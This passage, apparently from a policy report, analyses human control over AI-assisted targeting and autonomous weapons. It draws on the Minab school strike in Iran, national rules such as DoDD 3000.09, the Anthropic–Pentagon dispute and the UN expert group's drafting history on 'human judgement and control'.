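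The Israeli experiment that found no automation bias need not contradict the officers' accounts, because it compared trust in software with trust in colleagues, whereas the officers described superiors who demanded more targets. An analyst who has 20 seconds per name will not find out much more by being sceptical.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States used such software on a larger scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite pictures, intercepted signals and intelligence files on one screen. American officials said it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The system included Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven and Claude together suggested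 roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, counts 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days, about one every three minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, insisted that people would always make the final decisions. He also said, according to DefenseScoop, that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

On the first morning, American missiles apparently hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's study of satellite pictures, reported that the school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between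 2013 and 2016.

Leaks and letters from Congress suggest that several people could have caught the mistake. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but according to The Decoder the military's systems did not pass it on. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, then reportedly set the coordinates from the old file without checking it against current images (Just Security).

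Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who told CNN that senior officers had bypassed database warnings that their intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is right, the people in the loop overrode the software's warnings.

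Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people rather than AI, and officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause. That seems correct about the outdated label given to the school, which was years older than the war. It does not rule out that the wider system contributed, because a tool that compresses days of planning into minutes also removes time in which someone might have ordered a new image. Semafor notes that new walls and a separate entrance were visible from space, but that reviewers who saw only the outdated file had little reason to doubt it.

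The Pentagon had also cut by 90 percent the teams that check targets for risks to civilians, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). In an earlier test of Maven, the software was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Lawfare argues that the fault lay in how the Pentagon used AI rather than in its decision to use it, and the staffing cuts are good evidence for that view.

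A UN fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different account in September, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission said that American forces had acted on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was reckless and a war crime. The two accounts are compatible if planners placed the commander in a building that an old file listed as part of the base, but no public document confirms this. Cooper said in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). The UN mission found no evidence of military use of the school itself.

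The Pentagon's investigator reportedly submitted a first report in April. By early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike, although one official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review. In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the November elections. Most of what outsiders know about the decision to strike therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom have reason to blame another office.

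After the Minab strike, Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases. More warnings should help analysts who have time to follow them up, but they would not have changed much at Minab if commanders were already ignoring the warnings they had.

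### Where the pressure comes from

Armed forces give two main reasons for moving from human approval to human supervision, or to even less human control: the enemy may jam the operator's link to the weapon, and there may be no time to ask for approval. The cases only partly support these reasons.

Speed is decisive on a warship, where a crew has no time to discuss a missile five seconds away. The deaths of sailors on the Stark are a strong argument for automatic fire. The argument was weaker for the Patriot, because its crew had a minute and a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. After examining the results, the Defense Science Board recommended moving back towards human control, so the trend is not solely towards automation. The same panel would probably have been more cautious about adding a human step if the missile attack had been heavier.

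No physical constraint forced commanders to select targets quickly in Gaza and Iran. They wanted many targets quickly because a surprise attack does the most damage at the start, before the enemy disperses. This is a real military advantage, but commanders can choose to give up some of it to allow more time for checking. Planners can also check fixed buildings months ahead, even for a surprise attack. The school in Minab, for example, had been separate from the base for about ten years, so planners could have checked it well in advance or delayed the strike to do so.

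Governments could stretch a rule's exception for urgent attacks to cover any campaign in which headquarters wanted to act quickly, unless the rule specified that the urgency must come from an incoming weapon.

So far, jamming has more often forced pilots to decide earlier than eliminated the human decision. Ukrainian pilots approve a target and then lose contact with the drone. The danger is that the time between approval and strike will grow. A drone that can fly the last 500 metres alone could fly the last five kilometres with better software and without a very different design, but from that distance the pilot may only be able to choose a road to search. Whether armies let drones fly that far alone probably depends on how well fibre-optic cables and jam-resistant radios work, and on how many pilots they have.

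### Approvals without much review

A person formally approved the attack in the Tornado case, in the Gaza strikes that the officers described, and at Minab. The Patriot crew had a label for the target and a minute to decide. The officers in Gaza reportedly had a name and 20 seconds to decide, and the commanders responsible for the Minab strike had a target file with a warning attached. All three cases would satisfy a rule that required only a human decision before each attack.

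The claim that human review has shrunk also needs a baseline, and review was often poor before any of this software existed. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white car around Kabul for hours before the military destroyed it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The analysts were not short of time, but they had decided early that the driver was a terrorist, and then read innocent acts, such as loading water containers, as signs of a plot.

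The evidence of a decline is strongest for the United States, where the reported cuts to civilian-harm teams came before an unusually fast campaign. The evidence for Israel depends on officers' memories of how they worked in earlier wars. The pattern does not really appear in Ukraine, because a pilot who marks a tank on live video examines the target itself rather than someone else's conclusion about it.

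Official statements do not help much here. Cooper's assurance that people make the final decisions may be entirely true, but it does not cover how long they take or what they see. The American delegation was similarly cautious at the GGE session in Geneva, which opened two days after the Minab strike. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, it refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Under that wording, a commander who honestly relied on an old file could probably claim good faith.

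### The attacks that nobody reports

The known cases are a biased sample because investigators and journalists study disasters. When a reviewer rejects a proposed target after seeing a playground there, or a naval officer switches off a gun as a helicopter approaches, there is no disaster for them to study. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often people intervene in this way.

Reporting bias can also hide mistaken strikes. The world learned about Minab because the building was a school with a website and the victims were children. A mistaken strike on one man in a car leaves few witnesses, and the army may record him as a fighter. Known errors are therefore a minimum, and dividing them by the number of strikes does not give an error rate. One known disaster among the 5,500 strikes in Iran does not show whether review was careful, since careless review could have had the same result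 by luck.

A case also cannot show what would have happened under another arrangement. Without Maven, the United States might have struck fewer targets in the first days and not hit the school, or it might have struck the school anyway from the same list. The Patriot's automatic procedure killed three airmen, but a slower one might have let a missile reach a camp full of soldiers.

Better evidence probably exists, because targeting software can record what it proposed, who opened the file, how long they spent on it and what they decided. A few months of these records from Gaza or Iran would show how often reviewers rejected its proposals and whether they were right. Neither government has released such records.

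## National rules and voluntary pledges

Armed forces release little about how their personnel review targets, but several governments publish the rules personnel are supposed to follow. The American, British, French and Australian rules all give people some role in the use of force, but none requires a person to approve each attack.

### The American directive

The United States has published the most detailed rules. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Designers must build both so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

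The armed forces must test each weapon realistically, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The tests must give them enough confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If it has also lost its radio link, it cannot receive that input and must end the engagement. The controls must also show the operator which actions the person performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off.

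Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of senior officials. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. A second review is required before the forces field the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A weapon may have to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, mission, environment or intended targets change substantially.

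These officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use. Once they have approved a drone, a unit could launch it repeatedly without anyone approving a particular target.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
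- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The two exemptions for defence cover only "materiel targets", meaning objects. A gun on a base's perimeter that selected people by itself would need the senior review even with a supervisor watching. American procedure therefore already distinguishes between people and objects when determining which weapons need the senior review. The ICRC wants a treaty to use the same distinction to ban weapons.

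The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons, which excludes decision-support software such as Maven. Its standards therefore cover the missile that hits a proposed target but not the database that supplied the target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating an AI-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could also bring many radars, databases and office computers under weapons review.

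Senior officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out. The clinic complained that the process had little transparency. Human Rights Watch objected to the directive allowing foreign sales, because the United States no longer has exclusive control over weapons once they leave the country.

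The directive does not require a human in the loop, because deciding where and when to launch a weapon can count as judgement. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That misdescribes the text, which provides for a senior review of weapons that select their own targets. The review would be pointless if an operator always selected them. The official's claim may be closer to the truth about current practice, since Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had fielded such an offensive weapon, although the Pentagon had not directly denied it.

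### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the GGE adopted its elements in Geneva. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the description above covers the 2023 text.

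The memorandum gives some idea of what the president wanted. It calls for faster adoption of AI and an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor on the loop has that ability, so an update could follow the memorandum closely without requiring anyone to approve an attack.

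A week later, Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026). Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the armed forces would want reliable weapons anyway, but that Congress could usefully put the human role into law.

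A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but attach conditions to it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of its target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

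This would amount to a human-on-the-loop rule with a log, considerably stronger than the directive. It would also be harder to change, since a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two Democrats, so the idea has some support in both parties. But the House committee's version was sparser, and in July the Arms Control Association called final passage uncertain.

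The Pentagon is setting up a four-star command to bring its drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. If the command succeeds, American forces will have many more uncrewed weapons, and having a person approve each attack would take many more operators.

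### Britain, France and Australia

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A commander who confined a drone to one valley for one hour could therefore meet the standard without watching it. A House of Lords committee objected in December 2023 that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, which made it hard to tell what the policy covered.

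France has used stronger language. In 2019 Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond all human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee explained that this ruled out weapons that could change their own rules of operation and attack without any human assessment of the situation. The committee accepted, under conditions, weapons to which commanders hand over some functions within a framework they have set. The refusal therefore covers few weapons that any army would want, because commanders have little use for a weapon that can change its own orders.

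Australia's 2019 paper for the GGE described a "system of control" that people exercise in stages, through design, legal review, training, rules of engagement and the planning of each operation. No single stage has to include approval of the target.

| Country | What people must do | How they can do it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Exercise judgement | Select the targets, supervise the weapon, or decide to launch one that selects its own |
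| United Kingdom | Be involved | Supervise in real time or set limits beforehand |
| France | Keep command and control | Assess the situation and set a framework that the weapon cannot change |
| Australia | Exercise control | Apply a series of checks, from design to the planning of an operation |

In the American directive, senior officials "approve" weapons rather than individual targets. A government could satisfy the other verbs with a person in the loop, a person on the loop or, in some cases, careful planning alone. An ally or an enemy reading these documents therefore could not tell whether a person would see a given target before it was hit.

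China called for human control of weapons in a 2021 position paper on military AI, but has not published rules for its own forces comparable to the American directive.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States has also tried to spread its approach abroad. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Under the revised text, states should make sure that personnel use military AI with "appropriate care" and are trained well enough to understand its limits and resist automation bias. States should also have safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses.

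Nearly sixty states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Turkey, had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China, Russia and India had not. The declaration is not legally binding. A state can comply with it and still field weapons that choose their own targets, provided it has tested the weapons, trained their users and kept the weapons within a human chain of command.

The February 2023 draft of the declaration included a request that states keep human control over nuclear weapons. The drafters removed it before November, even though the United States, Britain and France had already accepted it as their own policy. This probably made the declaration easier for other governments to join, but it also removed the clearest requirement for a human decision.

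The first draft appeared at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, supported a separate call to action from the summit. They called for human oversight of AI systems, while acknowledging that people have limited time and capacity. Israel attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

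The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, agreed on more specific wording. Its "blueprint for action" called for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. About sixty states, including the United States, endorsed it, but China did not.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 attending states signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. These commitments are modest, and the American directive already contains most of them. The United States therefore probably declined to sign more because it was reluctant to make international commitments about AI than because it disagreed with these particular ones. If so, even softer wording would not have persuaded it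 to sign.

### Why nuclear weapons were easier

Governments have come closer to agreeing on a human in the loop for nuclear weapons than for any other kind. At a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such actions, a phrase the Pentagon avoids in its directive on other weapons.

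On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, but it was narrower than the 2022 pledge. Because it mentions only the decision, it would allow software to interpret the radar data and report incoming missiles to a president, who would then be relying on the software's assessment much as the Patriot crew did in 2003. The 2022 pledge addresses this danger by keeping people involved in "informing" the decision, though it does not specify how much of the analysis they must do themselves.

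In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It urged nuclear-armed states to declare that these systems would stay under human control and would not start a nuclear attack on their own. More than 110 states voted in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against. A government that has made this commitment itself may therefore still oppose a resolution that sets it as an expectation.

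Several things made agreement easier here than it would be for drones or ships' guns:

- **Leaders want to keep the decision.** No president wants a machine, or a colonel, to start a nuclear war. The nuclear powers had built procedures to prevent this long before anyone asked them for a pledge.
- **Waiting costs less.** A country with missile submarines at sea can usually absorb an attack and still retaliate, while a ship's crew that waits too long may be dead.
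- **There are few decisions to make.** A president might have ten minutes for a single choice, while an air campaign can require hundreds of choices a day.
- **Each side fears the other's mistakes.** China is safer if an American computer cannot launch by itself, and the reverse is also true.

Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership, reportedly left the launch to officers in a bunker.

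Few of these conditions hold for conventional weapons. An army gains something by letting a jammed drone continue, and it gains more if its enemy does not do the same. A planned strike on a fixed building comes closest to meeting the conditions, because the attacker has days or months to check the target and loses little by requiring a named officer to approve the strike. Armed forces would give up much less under a rule that began with such strikes than under one that began with drones at the front.

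The Senate's draft defence bill would turn part of the American nuclear pledge into law by prohibiting the armed forces from using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop them from using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon was negotiating with the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude model was already part of Maven, for the right to use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according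 to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about human approval than the reaction suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without people, but accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary. The company did not object to software that proposed targets for people to approve. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operated without human involvement. The two sides mainly disagreed about who could set the limit. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it could carry out, and an elected government has a reasonable claim to make that choice itself.

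The phrase "any lawful use" does little to keep a human in the loop, because the law of war contains no general duty for a human to approve each engagement. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced just after the break with Anthropic, has a similar weakness. The terms OpenAI published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive requires room for human judgement, which a lawyer could argue is less than control. The Pentagon could also strengthen or weaken the clause by rewriting its policy.

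Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the Pentagon's decision a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, and urged the governments then meeting in Geneva to push back. The Pentagon's refusal to accept a contractual ban shows only that it wanted to keep the option of using Claude in such weapons, not that it planned to do so.

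Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. The cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so they are unlikely to settle whether a person must approve an attack.

The June memorandum made the government's position general policy. It bars companies from having the ability to block the use of, or disable, an AI system on which American forces depend, and requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. A supplier can still decline to sell to the Pentagon, but it will find it much harder to sell a model and keep a veto over how the armed forces use it.

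### Whether practice could become a norm

A shared norm can develop without a treaty, either as customary law or as a political expectation. Customary law forms only when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. The documents on conventional weapons provide little evidence of that belief. Governments present them as policy, and NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon three months to rewrite the most detailed one.

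Practice also varies. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence says can select and attack targets without an operator, Just Security reported. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some American military leaders have said the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. A norm is fragile if each government will follow it only as long as its rivals do, especially if nobody can tell whether the rivals are following it.

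Another voluntary pledge has done better, partly because violations would be easy to see. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than thirty other governments have since made the same promise. If one of them broke it, radars around the world would detect the debris. A drone that attacked without human approval would leave no comparable evidence of the violation.

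A looser norm is more likely. The published rules and declarations already overlap on testing weapons, training their users, keeping a responsible chain of command and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. If governments keep repeating these commitments and begin to criticise one another for breaking them, they could become a standard that even states that have not joined the declarations find awkward to ignore. That standard would support human supervision where the weapon allows it, but would not give anyone grounds to complain merely because nobody approved a particular attack.

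Governments could move closer to an approval norm by making narrower promises than they have so far. A group of states could pledge that a named person will approve every planned strike on a building, or every attack whose intended target is a person. They could publish the orders that put the pledge into effect and report how often reviewers rejected a target. Armed forces that already work this way would give up little, and the figures would reveal less about their weapons than a technical inspection would. The pledge would not bind states that stayed out, and a new government could withdraw from it, as the American refusal to sign at A Coruña suggests.

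## The drafting record: how the expert group's wording on the human role changed

Most of the published national rules allow a commander who has planned an attack carefully to let the weapon operate without further human involvement. The governments that issued those rules also sit in the GGE, where any of them can block a sentence, and they argued for three years over how much more a shared text should require.

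The argument is fairly easy to follow, because the chair kept publishing new drafts and the open meetings have transcripts. One transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), covers an afternoon in the final week when 29 speakers discussed almost nothing but the human role. The transcripts are not official records. Speech-recognition software produced them, and it occasionally writes "LAWS" as "loss", so they are a good guide to what each speaker wanted but not to the exact wording.

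### From responsibility to control

In 2019 the Group agreed on eleven guiding principles. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) quotes the one closest to the question of approval, which says that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained". This requires very little, since a commander who launches a drone and stops monitoring it is still responsible for whatever it hits. The Group's report that year was a little more specific. As the American delegation recalled in 2026, it required people to apply the rules on attacks through a responsible chain of command. It also accepted that the law might require someone to intervene in a weapon's operation where feasible.

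One of in den Bosch's predecessors as chair tried stronger wording. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, the possible points of consensus included a duty on states to ensure that an operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context". Judging the context still differs from judging the target, since an officer can know a valley well without knowing which vehicle in it a weapon will hit.

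The Group's 2023 report changed the wording from responsibility to control. It stated that control over these weapons was needed to uphold the law of war, and that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The word "human" did not appear before "control", an omission that returned in the final week of the talks three years later.

According to Digital Watch, one of In den Bosch's early drafts, from November 2024, would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human judgement and control. Article 36 (2025) found two large gaps in this draft. The draft did not clearly require users to understand a weapon and its likely effects in the place where they meant to use it, and it contained little about weapons that target people.

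The adjective "context-appropriate" made it hard to know what the prohibition would have covered. In mid-2025 the chair asked delegations whether the law always required direct control or oversight while a weapon selected and engaged its target, or whether people could sometimes exercise their control earlier, before the weapon began choosing. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduced the questions. Most of the later drafting assumed that earlier control was sometimes enough, although an approval rule depends on control always being required during selection and engagement.

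### The draft of December 2025

By 18 December 2025 the prohibition had become a recommendation. Under the GGE on LAWS draft of that date, human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law, and states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. The draft used firmer language elsewhere, for example prohibiting the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. There would therefore have been little basis for holding a state responsible if it ignored the recommendation on control but broke no other rule.

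Several other provisions dealt with the people who use the weapon. States were to provide understandable controls, train operators in the weapon's limitations, test it in realistic simulations and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". They also had to have a way to investigate incidents. These are sensible responses to the experiments on operators, but an inspector could not measure compliance with the recommendation on automation bias.

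The draft opened with the understanding that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did, so the group could still remove any line. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the chair in January that the text was a good basis for negotiations but "not an end in itself".

### Care instead of control

In March 2026, the United States proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". According to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, American delegates had already argued at the spring 2025 session, and argued again at the spring 2026 session, that existing law did not require standards such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They also thought such standards could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities.

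Pakistan gave the clearest answer to this in September, when its delegate said that care is a standard of conduct and capacity is an ability to act. Suppose an officer studies a district for a week, finds no civilian traffic and launches a drone that nobody can recall. An hour later a column of refugees turns onto the road. The officer acted carefully and in good faith, which meets a standard of care, but can do nothing to protect the refugees. Under a standard of control, someone would have to explain why nobody could stop the drone.

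The American wording applies a legal rule about blame to a paragraph that was supposed to set out what people must be able to do. Under that rule, commanders are judged on what they could reasonably have known, since judging them by the outcome would be unfair.

The phrase did not replace "control" in the September drafts, but part of the idea returned elsewhere when the United States suggested that people should weigh the circumstances of an attack "in good faith" on the information reasonably available at the time. Israel said it could consider this suggestion favourably.

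### Two words change places

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a full draft report dated 7 July 2026 and a revised draft dated 3 September. The July draft had a paragraph on "human judgement and control", which listed four measures and clarified that this did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. At the final session, which opened on 31 August, the chair suggested changing the phrase to "control and human judgement".

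Delegates spent hours on the change because in the new order "human" describes only the judgement. Pakistan objected that this encouraged readers to think a machine could exercise control, even though people set the area, the time limit and the target profile. Norway was very sceptical of the reversal and said that the existing phrase, "human judgement and control", was already "a major concession". Belgium likewise called the existing phrase a compromise for states that had originally asked for meaningful human control.

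Britain wanted the new order for the same reason Pakistan disliked it. Its delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that keeps an attack lawful, and that focusing on one person at one moment would miss the rest, such as testing and how armed forces govern their equipment. Israel feared that the old phrase suggested ongoing human control while the weapon was operating. Australia, Japan and Singapore also supported the change or thought it went in the right direction.

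China agreed with Pakistan and the African states on the order of the words and said that human control should be the core of the paragraph, but it wanted to loosen several of the limits in the practical measures. A government's support for the phrase "human control" therefore does not reliably indicate how much control it will accept.

The inversion appears to have survived, since Turkey referred to "control and human judgement" throughout the text when it commented on the final draft on 4 September.

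### Deciding beforehand and being able to act later

A second dispute, over a single clause, had more practical consequences. The chair suggested that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with the law.

Pakistan pointed out that, because of the word "provided", a state could satisfy the paragraph just by determining in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway made a related point, citing Article 57, which requires constant care and therefore a fresh assessment when circumstances change.

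Ireland proposed that people must also keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and could not work in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland wanted the quoted phrase removed, arguing that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack.

Norway made the stronger argument in this exchange. Its delegate explained that the clause required control only at the points where the law requires a judgement, when somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon. On this reading, a missile two seconds from impact raises no difficulty, because the duty to call off an attack binds only those who are able to do so. A drone with three hours of searching ahead of it is different, because somebody could keep a link to it or make it report back.

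Israel, by contrast, objected that even the chair's version might require a person to make a determination for each specific use, which it said the law does not demand. It proposed requiring only that the use comply with the law, which would have removed almost all reference to a person from the sentence.

On the afternoon of 1 September, nobody proposed that a person approve each attack. Sri Lanka came closest. It opposed the word "indirectly" as a loophole that would let machines attack without active real-time supervision, though it acknowledged the practical difficulties. The ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, and asked for control over the weapon's effects. By the final week, then, the main advocates of human control were arguing for something between supervision and careful advance planning.

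### What became of the measures

The practical measures show more about the text than the general phrases do, so the table tracks the measures from the December 2025 draft into the last week of talks.

| Measure in December 2025 | The last week | Who wanted what |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing legal obligations | The chair kept both parts and put them in separate clauses | China disliked "responsible" as subjective, Israel wanted only the chain of command, and the United States wanted an assessment of expected effects instead |
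| Limits on target types, duration and area | Still in the text under debate | China wanted to name only target types, while the ICRC wanted every limit to be obligatory |
| A limit on the number of engagements | Missing from the chair's suggestions | Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back, while Denmark welcomed its removal |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Kept, with "material" as the threshold | The United States saw practical and legal problems, and Israel wanted to bar only changes that would break the law |
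| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Still in the text under debate | The United States wanted "to the extent feasible", and China wanted designers to include it "as needed" |
| Use against military objects only | Gone by July | The ICRC asked for it back |

The draft clause on mission parameters let "a human" authorise a change. Belgium pointed out that this could mean an employee of the manufacturer, sitting in an office, approving a change the weapon itself had proposed. It wanted the clause to specify that this human must be a person operating the system.

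Not every American amendment would have weakened the list. The draft asked that users "can" limit a weapon's effects, but the United States objected that the law requires them to actually do so where necessary. Its delegate said three measures are always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. The United States also proposed measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, to the extent feasible.

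That last proposal is the closest the American position comes to human-on-the-loop supervision, but it requires supervision only where "feasible". An army could therefore meet the standard by buying drones without a return link, which nobody can supervise. A better clause would apply the feasibility test when the army chooses the weapon as well as when it launches it.

States also disagreed about whether the listed measures would be mandatory. Pakistan, Bangladesh and the ICRC did not want governments to be able to choose among them. Australia refused any wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Israel wanted them introduced with "can include, where appropriate". The chair's suggested opening avoided the question by saying only that the measures "include" the following. Norway thought this clever because it made them neither mandatory nor optional. However, the wording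 would leave a soldier unable to tell whether a time limit, for example, is compulsory.

On 3 September the chair made further changes, which he explained that morning, according to the United Nations transcript. He deleted a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

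The chair also changed a provision on understanding the weapon. Under the December text, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee understanding, so under the new draft states would ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". This is easier to achieve, but a weapon with a good manual would meet the standard even if no operator had read the manual. The revision moved away from the clear requirement Article 36 had asked for, that users understand their weapons.

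Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum substantive basis. After the final report was adopted, Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that it regretted that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the Group, but considered the text sufficient for starting treaty negotiations.

### The two provisions the ICRC wanted added

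The ICRC took much the same view of the July draft in its August working paper. It wanted states to keep the text as a baseline for negotiating a binding instrument in 2027. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the November conference did not go that far. But the ICRC paper also warned that the elements risked merely restating existing law, and proposed two additions.

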